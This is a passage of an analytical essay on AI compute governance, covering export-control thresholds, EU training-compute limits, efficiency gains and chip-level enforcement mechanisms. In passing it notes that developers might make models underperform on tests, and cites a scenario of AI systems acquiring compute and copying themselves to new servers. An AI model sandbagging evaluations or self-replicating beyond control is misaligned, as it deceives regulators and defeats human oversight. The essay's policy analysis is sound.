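| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 752 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 502 |

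The B300 is unusual because its TPP is based on its 4-bit speed. NVIDIA made the chip six times as fast at 4-bit arithmetic as at 16-bit, instead of the usual four times. A customer who trains in 16 bits therefore gets a third less computing from the permitted number of B300s than from the permitted number of B200s.

At 40% utilisation, 12 million TPP allows 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days of 16-bit training, 4.7 × 10^24 with 8 bits, and 9.3 × 10^24 with 4 bits, which is close to the EU threshold. The 8-bit and 4-bit figures are upper estimates, because utilisation usually falls as arithmetic speeds up, and current 4-bit training recipes keep some layers at 16 bits.

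Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s. Without a licence, a customer could use 757 H100s, just under the threshold, and complete the same training in 3,683 hours, or about five months. This estimate treats an hour on an H100 as equal to an hour on an H800, although the H100's faster links would probably shorten the run a little. Pretraining V4-Pro on the same 757 chips would take over 11 months at the speed per chip that DeepSeek measured for V3. A Chinese company could therefore still train a model like V3 on rented chips, but it would have little capacity left for experiments or a second model.

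### What TPP does not measure

TPP doesn't include running time, so the rule doesn't limit how long a customer can use the chips. TPP also leaves out memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but it has 76% more memory and reads it 43% faster. A customer who wants to run models therefore gets more from the same allowance by choosing H200s. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP, yet it generates text for a single user slightly faster than the H100 does.

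TPP also leaves out the speed of the links between chips, so the H800 and H100 have the same TPP despite their different link speeds. The US rules of October 2022 did include link speed.

Customers might also divide a training run among several data centres. BIS adds up capacity across "linked" data centres, even if the links are only digital. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 757 H100s from each of eight unrelated operators and connects them with DiLoCo, which needs only occasional exchanges of data. By Epoch AI's estimate of the losses, these 6,056 chips would do the work of about 4,000 in a single cluster. BIS could argue that such a run links the data centres, but each operator would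 see only its own share.

The rule also has geographical and legal gaps. The National Law Review notes that its text doesn't cover chips in data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that BIS used to advise companies that renting out computing capacity fell outside its export rules. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. That history could help a company challenge the rule in court.

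### Using more inference instead of more training

A developer can often get better answers from a model without training it further, by having it write a longer chain of reasoning or by having it make many attempts and keeping the best. If a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. Making many attempts works best where a correct answer is easy to recognise, such as when a program has to pass a set of tests.

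Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the most efficient amount of inference compute usually makes up for about 100 times less training compute. In maths and coding, 100,000 to a million times as much inference compute can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute. They warn that estimates like these come from experiments that weren't designed to measure such savings.

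Training a smaller model and using more compute per answer can save compute overall for someone who needs only a few answers. Suppose a large model takes 2 × 10^25 operations to train and 10^14 to answer a question, while a small one takes 2 × 10^23 to train but 200 times as many operations per answer, or 2 × 10^16. The small model uses less compute overall until it has answered about a billion questions. A company serving the public would soon pass that point, but a group looking for a few software vulnerabilities wouldn't.

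V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, is a real example. It activates 13 billion parameters per token and trained on 32 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, a quarter of the EU threshold. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, it performs about as well as GPT-5.2 on reasoning tests when it generates enough intermediate steps. But its knowledge is weaker, so extra inference doesn't replace everything training provides.

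EU rules count the inference that produces private training data, including attempts generated for reinforcement learning, but not the computing that users do after release. A training threshold can't include this later computing because the developer doesn't know in advance how much a user will need for a problem, and for an open-weight model it may never find out how much was used.

### The dispute over fixed thresholds

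Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made the best-known case against these laws in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She doubts that training compute measures risk well and expects fixed thresholds to become obsolete quickly. Pistillo and Villalobos quote her objection that many large improvements are "completely ignored by compute thresholds since they don't contribute to training FLOP". They also cite the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who warns that a threshold encourages developers to keep models just under it without making them less dangerous.

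Later models support Hooker's point. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, GPT-4 was trained with enough compute to meet the threshold for the EU presumption. Kimi K2.5 is much more capable, but its training took less than a third as many operations, which would put it below the threshold.

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends a narrower role for thresholds, as a first filter for choosing which models regulators examine more closely. A developer can estimate a model's training compute, but not its capabilities, before there is a model to test. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly calls compute a very imperfect proxy for risk and argues that regulators shouldn't base high-stakes decisions directly on it.

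This answers Hooker's objection better for harmless models that the filter flags than for dangerous models that it misses. The developer of a harmless model loses some time and money proving that it is harmless, but a dangerous model that the filter misses gets no closer examination unless regulators have another way to find it. In the EU, the Commission can also designate models below the threshold, so it is acceptable for the threshold to miss some dangerous models, provided the Commission monitors models below it and uses that power.

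*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues against basing security policy on compute at all. Its examples include small models that the Ukrainian military runs on hardware about 14 times less powerful than an H200, and a dataset of Chinese origin for training software to find radar and missile components on allied destroyers. No threshold on training compute would cover such systems, but they are specialised tools, and the AI Act's threshold applies to general-purpose models. The examples are a good reason not to rely on compute limits for all military risks, but they do less to justify dropping those limits for the models they were written for.

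Pistillo and Villalobos want to keep thresholds but close their loopholes. They propose counting fine-tuning, one such loophole, once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. The EU already counts a developer's own fine-tuning, but another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, according to the Commission's FAQ. For V4-Pro, a third is about 3.2 × 10^24 operations, nearly as many as V3's entire pretraining, so hardly anyone who adapts the model would reach it.

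Another loophole is model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model instead of starting again. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20% to 76% of the compute needed to train from scratch. With a 76% saving, a model that would otherwise have taken 4 × 10^25 operations could stay just below the EU threshold.

### Would the proposed repairs work?

The simplest proposal is to revise the threshold regularly. The Commission can change the EU threshold and supplement it with benchmarks, but Ansari notes that the Act contains no formula for automatic updates. He cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26 operations and review it periodically.

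Whether a revision should raise or lower the threshold depends on the law's purpose. A law aimed at the most advanced models needs a rising threshold, because leading developers use more compute every year. If the law is aimed at a fixed level of danger, the threshold needs to fall as better methods let smaller training runs reach the same capability. The Commission says that "high-impact capabilities" don't refer to a fixed level, which favours raising the threshold. Setting it at 10^26 operations would spare developers of ordinary models some paperwork, but would exclude GPT-5 if Epoch AI's estimate is right.

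Legal thresholds could use effective compute, which adjusts the number of operations to account for better methods. A May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 took this approach, covering models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, judged by common benchmarks. Legislators removed the clause, and the governor vetoed the final bill.

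Such a rule needs an agreed rate of progress, and estimates range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. V4-Pro came out about 21 months after the AI Act took effect in August 2024. Its 9.7 × 10^24 operations would be equivalent to 7 × 10^25 operations using the methods of that time at the lowest rate, and 1.3 × 10^28 at the highest. A developer and a regulator could therefore defend figures that differ by a factor of almost 200. Judging performance by benchmarks, as the Californian draft did, avoids this calculation but turns the rule into a capability test.

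EU rules already cover some of the compute behind a model's training data, because developers must include the compute used to generate private synthetic data. Counting this compute is feasible but changes little. At an assumed 5,000 tokens each, the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1 took about 3 × 10^20 operations to generate, or 0.003% of the EU threshold. If DeepSeek had discarded nine attempts for every one it kept, the share would still be 0.03%. A developer can also exclude this compute from the total by publishing the data.

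Training the teacher took much more compute, but there is no obvious way to divide that compute among students. If all of it counted toward each student, anyone who trained a model on a few answers from Grok 4 would exceed both the European and the American thresholds. If the teacher's developer divided it among everyone who used the answers, each share could be negligible. Developers of closed models also rarely publish their training compute, and ordinary web text now contains many AI-generated answers of unknown origin.

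Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a rougher correction that assumes reusing a model cuts the compute needed by a factor of up to 10. If regulators applied the full factor to every distilled model, V4-Flash would count as 2.5 × 10^25 operations and V4-Pro as almost 10^26, putting both clearly over the EU threshold. But DeepSeek distilled V4 mainly from specialists it had trained itself, which saved little compute, so the full factor would greatly overstate the savings. And as more developers distil their own models, applying the factor becomes nearly the same as lowering the threshold tenfold.

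Capability tests measure something closer to what regulators care about. Gupta and Reddie propose "live" benchmarks that keep changing and test for specific dangerous abilities. These would account for gains from distillation, better data and efficient architectures, because a test doesn't depend on how the developer produced the model. They would also account for gains from extra inference, but only if testers use as much computing per problem as a determined user would. With less, a dangerous model could look safe.

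Tests also come late, since a model has to exist before anyone can test it. A developer that wants to avoid legal duties has a reason to make its model do badly on tests, or to stop testers from getting the best results out of it. Regulators can't test every model thoroughly, so they need a way to choose which ones to test. They can still use training compute for this if the threshold is low enough to include efficient models.

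Some laws also set conditions on the developer's size or the cost of training. SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. At V3's speed and DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 operations would cost about $130 million, so the two thresholds were close. V4-Pro's pretraining would cost about $12 million on the same assumptions. Software that makes training cheaper would put more models below the cost limit even if they took the same number of operations.

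California's revenue criterion exempts small companies from the heaviest duties, which is useful if the aim is to avoid burdening startups and universities. But developers must also meet the 10^26-operation threshold, so the criterion can only reduce the number with full duties. To cover capable models trained with less compute, a law would have to use developer size as an alternative to training compute, for example by including any developer that spends enough on research and inference. Even then, it would miss a small company that cheaply builds a dangerous model from someone else's weights.

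## The argument that efficiency defeats compute governance

Even a well-designed threshold covers less each year, because better methods let smaller training runs reach the same capability. The argument that compute governance must therefore fail has four premises:

1. A given dangerous capability takes a finite amount of training compute.
2. Better methods reduce that amount quickly.
3. Actors outside the limits get hold of those methods.
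4. Governments can't lower the limits as fast as the amount falls.

If all four premises are true, the limits eventually stop covering the capability. The argument doesn't establish when this will happen, although a limit that works for ten years is far more useful than one that works for two. It also applies only to the goal of keeping a capability out of everyone's reach, not to a government's goal of staying ahead of a rival.

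### Access and performance

*Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) distinguishes two effects of methods that need less data, and *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) applies the same distinction to compute. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, which also benefits the biggest spenders.

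For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. People with $5 gained access to that accuracy, while anyone still willing to spend $1,000 could train a better classifier. Pilz and colleagues write the relationship as:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h converts money into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve the first function and better algorithms improve the second.

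Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. As efficiency rises, the large investor reaches a given capability first, the company later and the individual last. By then, the large investor has moved well beyond that capability.

A government that wants to keep a lead cares about the gap between the large investor and the others. In the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores, capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so a tenfold advantage in compute is worth the same number of points whatever methods the two sides share. Shared progress therefore leaves the lead intact, although it shortens the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present level. A government that wants to deny a given capability to everyone cares only about when an individual reaches it. The leader's progress doesn't delay that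 date, and can bring it forward if the leader publishes its methods.

Whether a lead lasts also depends on how one measures it. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) compares someone who always spends $1,000 on training with developers whose spending grows exponentially. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better algorithms. The gap in loss between their models widens at first but then shrinks towards zero, because each increase in compute reduces loss by less.

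*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that this result doesn't hold for every measure. If a measure has a maximum, such as 100% accuracy, the gap always disappears eventually. If it has no maximum, the gap generally disappears only if the measure grows more slowly than log(log(compute)), which is extremely slow.

Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. At that rate, if a leader always has 1,000 times as much compute as a follower, the follower's error rate is always 2.9 times as high as the leader's.

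| | Leader's errors | Follower's errors | Gap in accuracy | Leader completes 100 steps in a row | Follower completes 100 steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 5% | 14.5% | 9.5 points | 0.6% | Almost never |
| After a millionfold rise in effective compute for both | 0.6% | 1.7% | 1.1 points | 55% | 18% |

The follower nearly matches the leader on single steps, but the leader is three times as likely to finish a long task without a mistake. Export controls can therefore preserve a large advantage in long, complex work even if ordinary benchmark scores converge. But some dangers begin at a fixed level of skill, such as the ability to give a novice reliable instructions for a known weapon. A more capable model elsewhere does not by itself protect against those dangers.

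### How much compute a dangerous capability needs

If a model already has a capability, the compute used to train it is an upper bound on what the capability needs. Nobody knows how much compute is needed for capabilities that no model has yet. Pilz and colleagues point out that a model's performance at predicting text improves smoothly with compute, while a practical skill may appear abruptly, so a government can't reliably calculate in advance where to set a compute limit.

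Gupta and Reddie object that danger doesn't depend mainly on compute. They would define weaponisation by what a system can do and what its users intend. Sastry and colleagues, who defend compute governance, concede part of this. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes better than people can, took less than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of GPT-4's total. Researchers with one GPU and $200 removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat. President Biden's executive order addressed this problem by setting its threshold for models of biological sequences a thousand times lower than the general one.

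These examples show that some dangerous capabilities take so little compute that practical limits never covered them. Those capabilities call for other safeguards, but the examples don't refute the premise.

A better objection is that the danger of a capability depends on the defences it faces. A program that finds common software flaws is dangerous while those flaws are widespread, and much less so once defenders have used a better program to fix them. In such fields, the compute needed for a dangerous model may rise even as the compute needed for a given level of skill falls. But this helps only where defenders can act on what they learn, and defenders with a better biological model still can't quickly immunise a population.

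### When one GPU is enough

Barnett describes a limiting case in *The Closing Window*, in which a single consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model. At that point, he writes, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible. The time until then follows from a simple formula:

years = ln(operations needed today / operations available) / ln(yearly efficiency gain)

A GPU that sustains 10^14 operations per second, about a quarter of an H100's rate at 40% utilisation, performs 3 × 10^21 operations in a year. A task that takes 10^25 operations today needs about 3,200 times as many. The table shows how many years it would take for the task to become small enough to complete in one year on different hardware. The larger machines run at 40% utilisation.

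| Hardware | 1.5-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 16-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU at 10^14 FLOP/s | 20 | 7.3 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| One server with eight H100s | 11 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 100 H100s | 5.1 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The last three rates span the main estimates of algorithmic progress. The first is what Gundlach and colleagues found for small-scale training between 2012 and 2023. Chips also improve. If a GPU at a given price becomes 1.4 times as fast each year, the 7.3-year figure falls to 5.6 years.

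The lowest rate deserves attention because the main estimates come largely from models much bigger than one GPU could train. Most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed came from changes that help more at larger scale. If a new method's advantage grew with compute as the transformer's did, that advantage would be almost ten times smaller on the single GPU than in a training run of 10^25 operations.

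*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point with an extreme model in which better algorithms improve AI only if there is enough training compute to use them. In that model, even a large number of excellent algorithms would not help someone with one GPU. But the paper adds that a long-term limit on compute could steer research towards methods that work well in small training runs, as already happens in some academic labs. Historical rates of algorithmic progress at small scale may therefore underestimate progress under strict limits.

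There are other reasons to doubt the fastest rates. The 60-fold estimate describes developers catching up with the leaders, which would slow down if governments stopped the leaders from training better models for others to learn from. Memory also limits what a single GPU can train. At 12 bytes per parameter, a gaming card with 32 GB could train a model with at most 2.7 billion parameters without moving data in and out of slower memory, and models of that size store few facts. Learning any skill must also require some minimum amount of computation, although nobody knows how close current methods are to it.

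Algorithmic progress could be faster than all these estimates if AI systems start doing the research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that this progress comes mostly from research and engineering, which AI systems may learn to do relatively early. New algorithms also need no factories, so a developer can use them in its next training run.

A single GPU could plausibly be enough to defeat denial in anywhere from two years to two decades. Small clusters will reach that point sooner, and a regime that leaves a hundred H100s unmonitored could fail within two years even if efficiency improves only 3-fold a year.

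### Who gets the methods

Efficient methods help people outside the limits only if they can learn those methods. Pilz and colleagues describe how leading developers have become more secretive. OpenAI published GPT-2's architecture, data and training methods in 2019, but almost none of this information for GPT-4 in 2023. Secret methods still spread, but more slowly, when employees change jobs, someone leaks them or other researchers make the same discovery.

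The secrecy is far from complete. DeepSeek publishes detailed reports and working code, and Google's researchers publish methods for training across distant data centres. Few of the innovations in Barnett's earlier study of algorithmic progress needed a leading company's resources, so outsiders can rediscover many secret methods. But knowing a method isn't enough to use it, because large training runs also take skilled engineers and a lot of trial and error. These requirements are a greater obstacle for small groups than for states.

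Outsiders can also skip training. If a developer releases a model's weights, or a thief copies them, anyone with the weights and enough hardware to run the model can use its capabilities. The best open-weight models trail the leading models by months, so this route is much faster than waiting until a single GPU can train the same model.

### Lowering the limit every year

A government can lower its limit as methods improve. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect an international body to monitor technical thresholds and countries to renegotiate them continually. They would also set a comparatively low performance threshold for registering data-centre chips from the start. A register costs little and would make it much easier to extend oversight to smaller clusters later.

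The difficulty is that the limit must fall a long way. Training a model with 10^25 operations in 90 days takes about 3,250 H100s at 40% utilisation. If methods improve 3-fold a year, 13 H100s could train an equivalent model in the same time after five years. If chips also get cheaper at the rate assumed above, those 13 would then cost about as much as two or three do now. If methods improve 60-fold a year, the limit must fall to a single H100 in two years.

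Each reduction in the threshold covers more chip owners, and the new ones have better reasons to object. With a threshold of 3,000 chips, a regulator deals with large companies and governments, but at 13 it has to inspect universities, hospitals and small businesses. Ansari cites a warning that lowering thresholds far enough to catch miniaturised AI systems would disrupt many harmless academic and commercial uses. The record so far isn't encouraging either, since Washington took a year to fix a flaw in its chip rules that it had recognised within a month.

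Gaming cards are the hardest chips to control. Aarne and Petrie would exempt them, because few people could gather enough of them for a large training run without attracting attention. They admit that if small amounts of computing turned out to be dangerous, recalling the cards already in people's homes would be impractical, and countries would have to rely on police and intelligence agencies. So the premise that limits can't keep up is weak as long as training takes thousands of chips, but it becomes strong once a dozen are enough.

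### One copy or thousands

Chips still matter after training, because each running copy of a model uses some of their capacity. A large company can run far more copies than a small group, and Pilz and colleagues expect this advantage to last even if both have equally good models. Governments can also limit harm by cutting off the computing power behind a large operation.

The difference in capacity is very large. Wang and colleagues' machine, which ran DeepSeek-V3 from ordinary memory, serves two agents at about 17 tokens per second each. DeepSeek's production system, running a smaller model, generates about 6,800 tokens per second on each Huawei 950DT, so 64 chips could serve roughly 22,000 agents at 20 tokens per second each. This estimate excludes the computation needed to read long prompts, which would be greater for agents that use many tools.

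Operations that depend on volume, such as personalised fraud against millions of people, mass surveillance of conversations, and replacing a large research staff, need the capacity to run many copies of a model. Other harms may need only one copy. Sastry and colleagues suggest that a future biological model might identify a new pathogen in a small number of runs, and they conclude that compute governance can't reliably reach hardware that runs only a few copies. Someone looking for a single flaw in an important program may not need many copies either.

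Running a machine for longer can make up for some of the missing capacity. In a month, the two-agent machine can write about 8,700 attempts of 10,000 tokens each. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, about nine will succeed, which is useful only if the user can recognise them. If success takes a million attempts, the machine needs almost ten years, and large clusters matter again.

The number of copies may also grow without the original user's help. Barnett considers systems that can obtain computing power and copy themselves to new servers. One running copy would be enough to start this growth, though it would still need chips to spread.

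Gains in inference efficiency also erode the serving advantage in absolute terms, because each one lets a small machine run more copies of a model. Capacity limits therefore work best against operations that must be larger than someone else's to succeed, and worst against harms that need a fixed, modest amount of work.

### The closing window and the moving frontier

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks whether governments could still stop AI development if they later decided they had to. The regime he considers would ban training above a set number of operations, move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that makes small training runs more capable. International inspectors would check that other countries did the same.

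The plan focuses on training because a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would also have to monitor inference. Deleting the model wouldn't be enough, because training spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves many intermediate versions, and no one can yet prove to a rival country that every copy is gone.

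Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the option to stop AI development. He considers five of them almost impossible to reverse, including algorithmic progress, since nobody can make researchers forget a published method. He expects no clear warning before the option disappears, so he recommends acting early. His proposals include tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing ways to monitor data centres and holding talks between the US and China, none of which stops AI development by itself.

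Aarne and Petrie draw a more optimistic conclusion from the same trend. Better methods also improve the largest models, so whoever has the most compute will usually have the most capable AI and can use it to defend against weaker systems. They think governing the "ever-moving frontier" will probably be enough, without maintaining fixed limits on capability forever.

This reply works for risks that first appear in the most advanced models and that society can learn to handle before other developers catch up. It depends on the leading developers continuing to advance. If they stop at a dangerous level, as Barnett's plan requires, the others keep approaching that level. Pilz and colleagues similarly argue that voluntary pauses become harder to maintain as more developers become able to break them.

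The reply also assumes that small groups can't obtain the weights of powerful models, but in 2026 companies release the weights of models only months behind the best. The reply does little to address risks for which attack is much easier than defence, or models that their own developers can't control, and Barnett's case is stronger for these dangers. Aarne and Petrie's case is stronger for hacking and other contests in which a better model can repair the flaws a weaker one would exploit. Neither side can yet say with confidence which kind of danger will come first.

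### Using the delay

If limits only postpone access, their value depends on what happens in the meantime. Pilz and colleagues want governments to make leading developers test their models for dangerous abilities and report the results, so that others can prepare before those abilities spread. Defenders could use the best models to find and fix software flaws. They could also guard against biological weapons by screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling laboratory equipment, measures that work even if everyone knows how to make the weapons.

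Defenders may have little time. Open-weight models trailed the leading models by four to seven months on AISI's cyber tests, and many organisations take longer than that to replace old software. Defensive measures also have drawbacks. Pilz and colleagues note that protecting people from AI-driven manipulation might involve monitoring private messages, and that automated defenders may need access to sensitive networks. Secret testing also gives the public less information than open publication would.

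Securing model weights prevents the fastest kind of spread, but quantization makes theft easier. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, copying a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes about seven hours at 16 bits per parameter and less than two in a 4-bit format. Companies can limit outgoing data and watch for unusual transfers, but these measures don't affect models that other developers choose to release.

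Governments could also discourage or forbid releasing the weights of dangerous models. Pilz and colleagues suggest giving only selected researchers access. Independent scientists would then need a company's permission to study its models, and small firms would lose a free starting point for their own products. Such restrictions are easiest to justify when tests have found a specific danger, and hardest when the only reason for them is that open models are efficient.

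Restricting research goes further. Barnett argues that any attempt to hold back AI for more than a few months would need it, and suggests tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. This is more feasible than it sounds, because relatively few people can advance the frontier. But researchers can move abroad, states can hide military programmes, and AI systems that do research would make restrictions on people much less effective.

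The restrictions would also be hard to confine to dangerous models. Latent attention and low-precision training make those models cheaper, but they also reduce electricity use and let universities work with modest hardware. In his earlier study, Barnett acknowledges that limiting innovation delays AI's benefits as well as its risks, but he considers some delay worthwhile. Withholding a few especially dangerous methods would have much smaller downsides than controlling a whole field, though it would also achieve less.

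### Mechanisms built into chips

Chips could enforce some limits themselves. Aarne and Petrie's flexHEG proposal puts a second processor next to the AI chip in a tamper-resistant case. This processor could prove to an inspector what the chip had done, or block a forbidden training run. Ansari assesses 20 mechanisms of this general kind, including some that need no new hardware. The table shows six of them.

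| Mechanism | How it works | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload classification | Recognises training from power use, network traffic and chip activity | Usable with cooperative cloud companies | Little testing against deliberate disguise |
| Location checks | Measure how quickly a chip answers known servers | Near-term | Reveal where a chip is, not what it does |
| Operation counters | Count the arithmetic on each chip | Needs research | No working prototype suited to enforcement |
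| Proof of training | Saves snapshots of the weights so that inspectors can repeat parts of the run | Needs research | No efficient protocol with proven security |
| Off-switches | Stop a chip when its licence expires | Needs research | Give the licensor power over other countries' data centres |
| Limits on chip-to-chip links | Prevent chips from forming large clusters | Speculative | Training methods that rarely exchange data |

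The mechanisms that an international treaty needs most are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that operation counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough of the world's chips, or five and a half to eight years in total. If efficiency improves 3-fold a year, the counters would be in place about when one GPU could do a task that now takes 10^25 operations. If it improves 60-fold a year, they would be several years too late for such tasks, although they could still help to govern larger models.

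One design adds 10,000 small security blocks to a chip, which together would use about half a percent of an H100's transistors. Making such hardware secure against a hostile government is much harder than fitting it on the chip, because that government has the chips in its own buildings. Ansari considers perfect protection unnecessary if tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find. Aarne and Petrie would take apart about one in every 1,000 devices after manufacture, which would give a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised devices.

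These mechanisms also depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips. If China can make enough of its own chips, it can leave the mechanisms out. Ansari cites a model of export controls in which very strict rules speed up the rival's own chip development, so using this leverage may shorten how long it lasts.

The political drawbacks could be greater than the technical ones. Monitoring every large cluster may expose trade secrets and private research. A system that can shut chips down gives its operators power over foreign economies, and an authoritarian government could use it against opponents. Gupta and Reddie add that large companies can afford to comply with compute rules more easily than small labs can, and that such rules can leave poorer countries dependent on foreign suppliers.

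Sastry and colleagues propose reducing these dangers by exempting consumer hardware and small clusters, using privacy-preserving methods and reviewing the controls regularly. For now, the exemption reduces safety only slightly, because the most capable models need industrial amounts of computing. But as the compute needed for a given capability falls, a government that wants to keep everyone from having that capability would eventually have to remove the exemption or accept that people can train a model with it at home.
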